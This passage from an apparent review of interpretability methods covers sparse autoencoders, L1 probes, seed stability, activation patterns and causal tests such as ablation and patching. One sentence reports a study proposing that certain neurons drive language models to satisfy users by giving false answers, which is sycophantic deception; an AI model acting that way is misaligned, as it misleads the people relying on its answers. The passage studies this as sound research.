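$$\tfrac12\lVert x-W_Dh\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1,\qquad h_j\ge 0.$$

The activation's entries (768 in the smallest GPT-2) take the place of the examples, and the correlation between two dictionary directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Each token needs its own solution. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes the SAE encoder as an attempt to approximate that solution in one pass.

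A standard solver starts with every latent at zero. Up to a constant factor, its first step gives

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_D^\top x-\lambda),$$

which is an SAE encoder with $W_E=W_D^\top$ and every bias at $-\lambda$. The solver's later steps subtract whatever the active latents already explain, but an encoder has no later steps. Suppose two directions have a correlation of 0.9, only the first feature is present, with strength 1, and $\lambda=0.1$. The first step gives 0.9 for the correct latent and 0.8 for the other. The full solution is 0.9 and 0. A trained encoder learns its own $W_E$ and can do better than this, but it still has to use the same weights whichever other features are present.

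In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy is lost by using an SAE's encoder instead of solving the Lasso separately for each activation. They trained a standard ReLU SAE on artificial activations with known features, then solved the Lasso using its dictionary. With 3,072 features, this raised the correlation between estimated and true feature strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 features, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, because the SAE had learned mostly wrong directions, which no solver could correct.

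### Correlated directions

Chaudhry and colleagues tested how correlation between directions affects SAEs. They built artificial activations in 256 dimensions from 1,024 known directions, with 16 active at a time. They set the typical correlation between pairs by giving every direction a shared component. At a correlation of 0, all the SAE designs they tried worked reasonably well. At 0.9, a TopK SAE with 16 active latents explained only 47% of the variance, and 97.7% of its latents were *dead* (never active). Their own design, which combines the elastic net's L2 term with the adaptive Lasso's unequal penalties, explained 51% of the variance, and 41% of its latents were dead.

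A correlation of 0.9 between all pairs seems much harsher than the conditions in a language model. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and found an average absolute correlation of about 0.04 between directions, close to the value for random directions. But in a TopK dictionary for the same layer of that model, Chaudhry and colleagues found that the closest pair had a correlation of 0.99. A real dictionary may therefore consist mostly of nearly perpendicular directions, with some near copies.

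### Must the irrepresentable condition fail?

Chaudhry and colleagues also state that the irrepresentable condition is "necessarily violated" in *overcomplete* dictionaries (those with more directions than dimensions), which are the kind used on language models. If so, the Lasso could never reliably identify the active features, even given the true dictionary.

The classical guarantee is less absolute. Let $k$ features be active, and let $m$ be the largest absolute correlation between any two directions. The quantity in the irrepresentable condition, which has to stay below 1, is then at most

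$$\frac{km}{1-(k-1)m},\qquad\text{which is below 1 if}\qquad k<\frac12\Big(1+\frac1m\Big).$$

This is Zhao and Yu's limit on correlations, solved for $k$. For $m=0.1$ it allows 5 active features, whereas many SAEs have 32 to 128 active latents per token. A better-arranged dictionary would not help much, because the Welch bounds, given in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), limit how close to perpendicular a large set of directions can be. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, $m$ is at least 0.035, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features.

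However, the condition often holds where the guarantee doesn't apply, because the guarantee allows for the worst arrangement of correlations. In the experiment with uncorrelated directions, chance alone makes the largest correlation about 0.3, so the guarantee covers only 2 active features. Yet a rough calculation suggests that the condition holds for over 90% of activations with 16 active features among 1,024 random directions. Even if every pair had a correlation of exactly 0.9, the condition would hold when all 16 features had positive strengths, although the quantity would be 0.993, leaving almost no margin.

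The statement is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it is probably right about many dictionaries in use. With 64 active features among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the same calculation gives about seven inactive directions that violate the condition on a typical activation. A trained dictionary with near-duplicate features should have more.

### Training again with another seed

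In real SAEs, training has to learn the dictionary along with the latents. This problem isn't convex, so different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many latents two SAEs share when only the random seed differs. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximise the average similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met this criterion. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had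 no counterpart in any of the other eight.

At least one of the unshared latents was more than noise. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. An auditor who saw this latent in a probe's list would have no reason to suspect that a dictionary trained with another seed might lack it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each latent's chance of reappearing in a run with another seed. A latent counted as reappearing if the other run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average chance was about 75%. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning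 they reappeared in at most 5%.

The higher agreement comes partly from a smaller dictionary and partly from an easier test, since Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match. Their stricter test seems more relevant to a probe, which uses only the encoder's output. The type of SAE matters as well, as Gerasimov and colleagues found:

| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
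|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible dictionary here but the worst reconstruction. Some of that reproducibility may come from duplicate features, which Choi and colleagues found to be common in ReLU SAEs. If a dictionary contains five copies of a common feature, all five can match the same latent in the next run.

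Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether the unstable latents matter. They set random stable latents to zero and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents are active less than half as often. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more.

This is more reassuring about the dictionary as a whole than about a probe. The damage is averaged over ordinary text, but a probe for a rare concept may need a latent that is active on one token in a thousand. The unstable latents also responded more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. A probe can easily select such latents when its dataset has a quirk, as with the full-stop latent that seemed to detect machine-written text.

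They explain the instability by proposing that the unstable latents lie in a subspace that every run finds but divides up differently. They showed how this could happen with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane equally well.

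In GPT-2, the main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. But the effective dimension of that subspace was about 60% of the full 768, so this agreement is far less informative than agreement on a plane would be. For a concept in this subspace, the choice of directions would not affect a dense probe on the activations, but an L1 probe on latents could return a different combination of latents for every seed.

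A control experiment supports using stability as a test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable, although many still received automatic descriptions that scored well. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents in the ordinary SAEs were still unstable.

### The same dictionary with different latents active

Two sparse autoencoders with matching dictionaries can still activate different latents on the same text. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while activating different latents on some inputs.

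They also measured this on Pythia-160M, using TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per token. After they paired the latents of two runs, the average cosine between paired directions was 0.81. But the Jaccard index between the sets of active latents was only 0.40, so two runs typically shared about 23 of their 40 active latents. For a probe, this overlap matters more than the similarity of the directions.

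Nelson and colleagues replaced the condition on the largest correlation with a milder one that concerns only latents the SAE uses. It requires the directions active on any two inputs, taken together, to be close to perpendicular to one another. If two SAEs satisfy it, reconstruct well and are given varied enough data, their dictionaries and latents must nearly agree. On Pythia, the change that helped most was simply letting latents take negative values, which raised the Jaccard index to 0.63 but made reconstruction slightly worse. An encoder with five solver-like steps gave the best reconstruction on Pythia but lowered the index to 0.38, even though it had worked almost perfectly on artificial data.

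### The wrong number of active latents

Perfect agreement between runs would still not show that the latents are right. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that an SAE allowed too few active latents learns mixtures of correlated features, and that this mixing lowers its reconstruction loss.

Suppose feature A is present, with strength 1, on 60% of the tokens where feature B is, and that the SAE can use only B's latent on those tokens. If that latent's direction is purely B, the average squared error from missing A is 0.6. If the direction also includes 0.6 of A, the error is

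$$0.6\,(1-0.6)^2+0.4\,(0.6)^2=0.24.$$

The mixed latent reconstructs better, although it now adds some of A on tokens where A is absent.

In their simplest experiment, five perpendicular features were each present 40% of the time, so two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an average of 2 active latents learned all five correctly. When they started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed only 1.8 active latents on average, training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the correlated feature. When the correlations were negative, the latents mixed in a negative amount of that feature.

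With 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE limited to 5 active latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. Ranking SAEs by reconstruction at a fixed sparsity would therefore place the correct dictionary below an incorrect one. Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct, whereas allowing too few affected every latent.

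This makes it less clear what a probe's selection of a latent shows. If the latent for French poetry also contains a little of every topic that tends to accompany it, a probe for one of those topics may give the latent weight, and an auditor would struggle to say why. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number of active latents that makes the dictionary's directions most nearly perpendicular on average. In Gemma 2 2B, this number matched the one that gave the best sparse probing results, and they conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents.

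This complicates the search for stability. In the table above, the TopK SAE with 32 active latents was more reproducible than the one with 64. If 32 is too few for that layer, that SAE's extra stability could come from learning the same mixtures every time.

### Gaps and near copies

A latent with the right general meaning may still miss part of its concept because of feature absorption, as with the mammal latent that stays at zero on pigs. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent absorption by breaking up the co-occurrences that cause it. During training, they replaced a random 30% of the tokens with an ellipsis before the text entered the language model. With 20 active latents per token, the absorption score (higher means less absorption) rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8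 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. With 80 active latents on Gemma, where absorption was already rare, the score fell slightly.

*Feature splitting* occurs when several specific latents in one dictionary take the place of a general latent in another. Choi and colleagues found one latent for baseball in a ReLU SAE on Pythia-160M, and several in their own dictionary for topics such as team names, pitching and field positions. Either dictionary could be a reasonable description of what the model represents. But a probe for baseball would select one latent from the ReLU SAE and perhaps four or five from the other dictionary, so the number selected depends as much on the dictionary as on the model.

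Dictionaries can also contain nearly identical directions. Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B that had 131,072 latents, at least 80% of them dead. The closest pair of directions had a correlation that rounds to 1.000. If both latents in such a pair are active on the same texts, which one the L1 probe uses will be arbitrary, as it is with neurons. Similar directions don't prove similar activity, so a researcher would need to check the correlation between the latents' values on the labelled examples.

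### Attempts at consistent dictionaries

Choi and colleagues dropped the encoder. Their method solves the Lasso for each activation during training, refits the selected latents without the penalty to undo the shrinkage, and penalises similar directions that are active together. They compared it with six SAE designs on two language models and two vision models, using three seeds. Their method's average cosine between matched directions was 0.84, and its average correlation between matched latents' values was 0.78. These are 18% and 36% above the SAE average, and 2% and 13% above the best SAE design on each measure.

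Without the penalty on similar directions, 3,191 of the 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M were duplicates, but the measured agreement between dictionaries was slightly higher, at 0.84 instead of 0.81. Duplicate latents can therefore raise a consistency score. The method also takes more compute to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 penalty on the SAE's own weights. The share of live latents found in all three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but roughly 90% of the latents died. In the setting for which they report counts, 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived, so the number shared across all three seeds rose from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would have learned much the same features.

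Another option is to train several SAEs and keep the latents that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many seeds, removed near copies, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 most reproducible ones. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This approach may suit an auditor better than a new training method, although it discards rare latents that appear in only some runs.

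More training data also helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. They used the strict test of Paulo and Belrose, and the table gives the share of latents in Gemma 2 2B that passed:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
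| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The accuracy of single-latent probes changed much less. In one ReLU configuration, it was 79.1% with 5 million tokens and 80.8% with 500 million. So two dictionaries can support nearly the same predictions even when most of their latents differ.

The study varied the amount of data, not the seed. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, independent runs probably agree less than the runs in the table.

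### Two selections

SAE training selects which directions become latents, and the L1 probe then selects among those latents. Refitting the probe on resampled texts tests only whether the probe's selection is reproducible, because the dictionary stays the same.

Instability from retraining the dictionary and from refitting the probe compounds. Suppose 42% of latents have a counterpart in another run, as in Pythia-160M, and a probe refitted on new texts keeps 80% of its selection, as the probes on BERT roughly did. If the two effects are independent, repeating both steps would produce a list that shares about a third of its latents with the first, for a Jaccard index of 0.2. With the 75% average from GPT-2, the lists would share 60%, for an index of 0.43. The true overlap could be higher, since probes may favour common latents, which tend to be more reproducible, or lower for a rare concept.

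*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) comes closest to measuring both. It trained SAEs on a small model of patient records and used the latents to predict deaths. Only 21% of the latents reappeared across three seeds. The main findings about prediction seemed stable, but the latents behind them varied between seeds by an amount the study did not quantify. Choi and colleagues also came close. They fitted probes to dictionaries from three seeds and found almost identical accuracy each time, but they did not report which latents the probes used.

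To measure this directly, one could train perhaps five SAEs with different seeds and fit an L1 probe to each on many random halves of the labelled texts. The lists of selected latents would vary within one SAE because of the probe's instability, and any additional variation between SAEs would come from the dictionary. One would have to match latents across SAEs by their activity on the same texts, because two latents with similar directions can be active on different tokens.

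The same experiment could produce a better explanation if a researcher pooled the latents of all five SAEs, clustered those that are active together, and reported how often the probe selects each cluster. Faletto and Bien's cluster method allows this because it works on any correlated coordinates. A cluster with members from every SAE and a high selection frequency would be stable across both SAE training and probe selection. A latent with no counterpart outside its own SAE might still be real, but an auditor should ask for more evidence before relying on it.

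## Does the model use the coordinates that the probe selects?

Even if a probe selects the same coordinates every time and each has a clear meaning, the model may not use them for the concept. A large coefficient doesn't even show that a coordinate is associated with the concept, because a probe can use one coordinate to cancel unwanted variation in another.

### Large coefficients on unrelated coordinates

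Suppose one neuron responds to French and also to legal language, while another responds only to legal language. Let $s$ measure how French a text is and $d$ how legal it is, and suppose the two are independent in the dataset. The neurons' values are

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d.$$

A probe can recover $s$ exactly by computing $x_1-x_2$. The second neuron then has a coefficient of −1, equal in magnitude to the first neuron's, even though its correlation with French is zero. The probe uses the second neuron only to remove the legal-language signal from the first, but an auditor who sees the negative coefficient might conclude that legal language counts as evidence against French.

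The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). In brain recordings, $d$ might be a heartbeat that reaches two sensors, only one of which also picks up the brain signal of interest. In another of the paper's examples, a sensor with no information about the two classes gets twice the weight of the informative one. The informative sensor alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the weighted sum of the two sensors has a correlation of 0.92, so using both helps the classifier.

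An L1 penalty doesn't reliably remove such a coordinate. If $s$ has variance 1 and $d$ has variance 4, a Lasso that predicts $s$ drops the second neuron only when $\lambda$ is at least 0.44. Without that neuron, the probe can't cancel the legal language, and its output correlates with $s$ at only 0.45.

Refitting the probe doesn't reveal whether the coordinates it selects carry the signal. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from 64 sensors, some of which picked up both a signal and a stronger distractor. Their classifiers, including an L1 logistic regression, gave large weights to sensors that picked up the distractor but not the signal. These weights were highly stable across datasets, so stability selection could easily keep such sensors.

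### Turning coefficients into activation patterns

The correction that Haufe and colleagues propose is to regress each coordinate on the probe's output $\hat s$. For a logistic probe, $\hat s$ is the weighted sum before $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. The slope for coordinate $j$ is

$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\hat s)=\sum_k\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,x_k)\,w_k.$$

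They call these slopes the *activation pattern*. The coefficients specify how to extract a signal from the coordinates, while the pattern measures how strongly that signal appears in each coordinate. For standardised coordinates, the pattern is guaranteed to be proportional to the coefficients only if the coordinates are uncorrelated. The exact probe for French has $\hat s=s$, so its pattern is correctly 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second.

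The correction works less well when a strong penalty distorts the output. This table gives the exact Lasso solutions for the same two neurons:

| $\lambda$ | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ | Pattern value of $x_2$, relative to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.775 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.325 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 80% |

At $\lambda=0.5$ the probe no longer selects the second neuron, which is unrelated to French. But the probe's output now contains as much of $d$ as the first neuron does, so the pattern wrongly links the second neuron to French. Haufe and colleagues warn that the quality of a pattern depends on how well the classifier extracts the signal. A simple fix is to use the covariance of each coordinate with the label itself, which for a yes-or-no concept is proportional to the difference between the class averages.

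In the simulation, the weights of the L1 classifier had a correlation of 0.65 with the true pattern, compared with 0.76 for an L2 classifier and 0.44 for a classifier without a penalty. After the correction, all three correlations rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. The simple covariance with the label had a correlation in the same range.

The corrected list is no longer short. If an L1 probe keeps only one neuron and drops another that has a correlation of 0.99 with it, the dropped neuron's pattern value is 99% as large as the kept one's when both are standardised. Haufe and colleagues point out that sparse weights can extract a signal that appears in many coordinates, and dense weights can extract one that appears in a single coordinate. An auditor who needs a short list can follow their suggestion to put the L1 penalty on the pattern instead. Each coordinate is then kept or dropped according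 to its own relationship with $\hat s$, so near copies stay together.

The sign of a coefficient can mislead in the same way. If the first neuron's value were $s-d$, the probe would compute $x_1+x_2$, and the legal-language neuron would have a coefficient of +1. Chen and colleagues intervene only on citation neurons with positive coefficients, reasoning that higher activity in them goes with more hallucination. A positive coefficient in a joint fit doesn't imply this. They could check it by comparing each neuron's average activity in correct and hallucinated references.

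Coefficients and class averages can differ a great deal. Blicharz and Grunwald compared the two on the coordinates that their BERT probes selected reliably, and found a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.14, depending on the text generator. Two random vectors with this many coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value, so the coefficients seem to have carried very little information about how much each coordinate differed between human and machine text.

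A pattern still measures only association. The latent that fires on full stops would keep a high value in a pattern for machine-written text, because its activation does differ between the classes in that dataset.

### Encoded information and used information

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested whether a model uses the coordinates that best predict a property. They studied grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in a multilingual version of BERT, across 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the residual stream at a layer.

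They ranked these coordinates in three ways. The first used the absolute values of a linear probe's coefficients. The second added coordinates one at a time, based on how much they helped a classifier that assumes normally distributed values. The third used the difference between class averages, which requires no probe.

High accuracy did not reliably indicate a good ranking. In about half of the combinations, one type of classifier was more accurate with coordinates taken in random or even reversed order than another was with its own top-ranked coordinates. Ranking by class averages usually did worse at prediction than the other two methods.

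To test whether the model uses the coordinates that the probe selects, the researchers edited the top-ranked ones in a word's representation and ran the model's remaining layers. They counted an edit as successful if the output kept the same base word but changed the attribute being tested, such as tense in the change from "makes" to "made". This test covered only English, Spanish and French because it needed software to analyse the output words.

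Setting coordinates to zero achieved very little. In most combinations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates at layer 2 without affecting the output. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words or punctuation. Shifting each coordinate towards its average for another value of the attribute worked much better:

$$h_j\;\leftarrow\;h_j+\alpha_j\,(q'_j-q_j).$$

Here $h_j$ is the coordinate's value, $q_j$ and $q'_j$ are its averages for the current and desired attribute values, and $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked coordinate to 0 for the lowest-ranked. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the 50 coordinates with the largest differences in class averages changed only the attribute in 37% of cases, while zeroing the same 50 never did.

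The table gives the success rate at layer 2 once further coordinates stopped helping much, followed by the number of coordinates edited:

| Attribute | Probe coefficients | Normal-distribution classifier | Difference in class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

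Ranking coordinates by the difference in class averages usually had the highest success rate and needed the fewest coordinates. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that this ranking tends to select coordinates the model uses. The normal-distribution classifier's ranking, which did best with small sets in the prediction test, did worst here. This is good evidence that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

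The advantage of class averages over probe coefficients is less certain because the test favours class averages. Each edit moves a coordinate in proportion to the difference between its class averages, so ranking by that difference also selects the coordinates that move furthest. A fairer comparison would use the same total shift for every ranking. The edits based on class averages also caused more unrelated errors. On another multilingual model, XLM-R, they did about as well as the edits based on probe coefficients.

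### Ablation and patching

These edits are examples of two general methods. *Ablation* removes the information in a coordinate, and *activation patching* replaces its value with one from another input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) distinguishes four versions for MLP neurons. The last column adds a common drawback of each:

| Edit | New value of the neuron | Drawback |
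|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The neuron may never be near 0 in normal use |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a separate set of prompts | The average may also be unusual, for instance if the neuron is always either 0 or 10 |
| Resampling | Its value on a different prompt | The new value may carry unrelated content |
| Patching | Its value on a chosen source prompt | The new value carries everything the neuron encodes about that prompt, not just the concept |

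The same paper measures the effect on the model's output through a *margin*, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus that for a chosen alternative. One of its questions has the answer "Scar" and requires "Simba" as an intermediate step. If an edit reduces the margin of "Scar" over "Simba" from 4 to 1, the relative effect is 3/4, or 0.75. A relative effect above 1 means that the edited model scores "Simba" higher than "Scar".

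Ablation and patching can give different results when a model has redundant neurons. Suppose two neurons both detect French, and a later layer responds if either is active. Ablating one of them on a French text has no effect because the other is still active. But patching its value from a French text into the model's run on an English text makes the later layer respond. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a neuron.

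### One neuron at a time in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues fixed a French neuron at zero, a test that meets most of the requirements for claiming that the model uses the neuron. They ran the whole model after the edit, and the loss rose on French text (by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest) but hardly at all on other languages. Zero is a reasonable value because the neuron is close to inactive on most other text.

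The larger model has about 524,000 neurons and the smaller about 12,000, so an effect 40 times smaller is perhaps unsurprising. It is still hard to say that the larger model depends on this neuron to handle French. However, an average over all tokens may hide larger effects on a few. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons help a model interpret ambiguous tokens. For example, one neuron in another Pythia model is active on the word "return" only in code written in Go.

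They chose these neurons using probes limited to one coordinate, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a set chosen by an L1 penalty. They also caution that probing alone offers limited insight into causation.

### Flipping the predictions of a second probe

Blicharz and Grunwald intervened on coordinates of BERT activations that an L1 penalty had selected. Each L1 fit selected between 53 and 92 of the 9,216 coordinates. A second probe, with an L2 penalty and access to all the coordinates, classified each text as written by a human or a machine.

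For the patching test, they took a human text and replaced its selected coordinates with those of a machine-written text from the same domain, such as news. They then checked whether the L2 probe changed its prediction, and repeated this with 20 random pairings of texts. They also ran the reverse test, and compared both with random sets of coordinates of the same size:

| Edit | Effect of the selected set | Comparison with random sets |
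|---|---|---|
| Machine values put into human texts | 1.07% to 8.15% of predictions flip | 10 to 16 times as many |
| Human values put into machine texts | 0.65% to 5.74% of predictions flip | 7 to 12 times as many |
| Selected values replaced by their averages | Accuracy falls by 0.03 to 0.11 points for five generators, and 1.06 for Cohere | Random sets cost 0 to 0.06 points |

In one case, replacing 62 coordinates of a news article raised the L2 probe's probability of machine authorship from 0.007 to 0.654. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the selected coordinates are sufficient to drive the probe's predictions and that the signal is "easy to inject, hard to erase". "Sufficient" seems too strong because at least 91% of the predictions didn't flip. Blicharz and Grunwald reply that the edits changed under 1% of the coordinates the probe reads, so the comparison with random sets matters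 more than the raw flip rate.

But BERT took no part in these tests. They edited stored activations and never ran the model again. Because the L2 probe is linear, with weights $v_j$, a patch on the selected set $S$ changes its score by exactly

$$\sum_{j\in S}v_j\,\big(x_j^{\text{donor}}-x_j^{\text{target}}\big).$$

The flip rate therefore depends on the data and on how much weight one probe gives to the coordinates that another selected. Both probes learned from the same texts, so we would expect the selected coordinates to produce a higher flip rate than random ones whether or not BERT uses them. We would also expect the ablation result, because the L2 penalty spreads weight over thousands of coordinates and the ablation leaves most of them intact.

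Also, BERT might never produce the edited activations. In a real run, changing a coordinate in layer 3 would affect the later layers. Editing the stored activations leaves the later layers unchanged, so neighbouring layers can represent different texts.

Such a test can mislead, as it does with the two neurons from the start of this section. The probe $x_1-x_2$ recovers French perfectly. Ablating $x_2$ changes the probe's output to $s+d$, and with the variances used earlier, its correlation with French falls from 1 to 0.45. A researcher who measured only the probe would conclude that the model uses the legal-language neuron to recognise French, even if it never does.

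### What a valid test requires

To validly test whether a model uses the selected coordinates, researchers can edit them while the model runs, let every later layer recompute, and measure the model's own output. This is awkward for machine-written text in BERT, because BERT was trained to predict missing words and doesn't output who wrote a passage. Researchers could still check whether each edit shifts BERT's predictions towards words that the machine text would use.

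*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) describes a useful design, although it doesn't select units with an L1 penalty. The model reads a sentence and names its psychological domain. The researchers set one group of units to their 99th percentile over the dataset and a competing group to their 1st percentile, which keeps each value within the range the model has already produced. They then measure changes in a probe's classification and in the model's answer. If only the probe's classification changes, the edit hasn't shown that the model uses those units for its answer.

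The change in output must also be specific to the concept. Ablating the legal-language neuron might well damage the model's predictions on French contracts, but it would damage its predictions on English contracts just as much, and a test on only French text would not show this. A general fall in accuracy after an edit is likewise weak evidence of what the edited coordinates do.

Finally, researchers need to compare the effect of editing the selected neurons with the effect of other edits. Editing random neurons from the same layers shows how much damage any edit of that size causes. Editing near copies of the selected neurons is a stricter comparison, because it tests whether the model relies on the selected neurons in particular.

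### Tests on neurons that an L1 probe selected

Some recent studies of hallucination neurons edit the neurons and then run the model. Gao and colleagues propose that the neurons they identified drive a tendency to satisfy the user even when that means giving a false answer. They scaled these neurons during inference and measured behaviour on four benchmarks. If they are right, suppressing the neurons should generally reduce false answers.

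Cavus and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out questions with five random seeds. They multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by 0, 1 or 2 and measured the share of correct answers. MedGemma is a medical version of Gemma:

| Model and questions | Neurons set to zero | No change | Neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, general trivia | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
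| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

The drop from suppression was statistically significant for both models, and Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. The evidence seems weak. Their significance test compares suppression with no change, not with editing random neurons. On Gemma, accuracy fell by 2.4 points with the selected neurons and 1.4 points with random ones, a difference of one point, or five answers in every 500. On MedGemma, editing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop from suppressing the selected neurons.

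Suppressing these neurons made the models slightly less accurate, which is also a problem for the claim that they cause hallucinations. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the selected sets included neurons with negative coefficients, some of which could support correct answers. Doubling the neurons lowered accuracy too, which would fit general disruption at least as well as control over hallucination.

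The effect of an edit may also depend on the subject of the questions. Vaddi and Vaddi, whose probes transferred poorly between domains, suggest that researchers who suppress hallucination neurons may need a different set for each domain. A test that finds no effect wouldn't prove that a model ignores the neurons. Other neurons that are near copies could make up for the edited ones, or, if the set mixes neurons with positive and negative coefficients, opposite effects could cancel out.

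As a stricter control, Cavus and colleagues propose editing neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones, but they have not yet done so. This would be especially informative for Gemma, where nearly all the selected neurons have such correlates. If suppressing the correlates alone had the same specific effect on false answers as suppressing the selected neurons, the model would be using a signal that both groups carry, and the L1 probe's choice between them would have no special significance. If neither edit had any effect, both groups should be suppressed at once, since each may be able to compensate for the loss of the other.

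## Do the selected coefficients help a person find faults in a probe?

An auditor usually wants to know whether a probe relies on the wrong cue and where it will fail. To measure how well a list of coefficients helps with this, researchers can give people the lists for several probes, some with a known fault, and count how many faults people find and how many faultless probes they reject. Researchers can also ask people to predict a probe's output on new texts.

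A person can audit a probe without showing that the model uses the selected coordinates, because those coordinates and their coefficients fully determine the probe's output. But the auditor still has to work out what each coordinate responds to, and most mistakes seem to happen at this step.

### Sparse final layers

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry ran some of the earliest tests of this kind in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021). They replaced the last layer of trained image and text classifiers with a sparse linear layer fitted with the elastic net. The new layer is essentially a sparse probe whose output is the classifier's decision. For ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, it used only 20 to 30 of 2,048 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

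In the main user study, online workers saw pictures of five features that the layer used for an unnamed class, with their coefficients. They then chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original dense one, and chance was 33%. The dense layer was bound to do badly, since its decision uses 2,048 features and workers saw only five. But anyone who reads only the largest coefficients of a dense probe has the same problem. In a sentiment classifier, the dense layer was 53% accurate when restricted to its five largest coefficients, and 91% accurate with those five removed.

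Wong and colleagues' best example of finding a fault involves a toxic comment classifier that its developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion or nationality as toxic. In the sparse version, such words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted *against* toxicity. Wong and colleagues then added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments, which flipped the sparse model's classification 74% of the time and the original dense model's 62% of the time. The sparse model's short list of features had therefore helped them find a fault in the original model.

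The sparse layer also helped to explain individual errors. For over 30% of its mistakes on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. Workers who didn't know the true or predicted class saw the top feature for the predicted class. They judged that it matched the misclassified image 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature.

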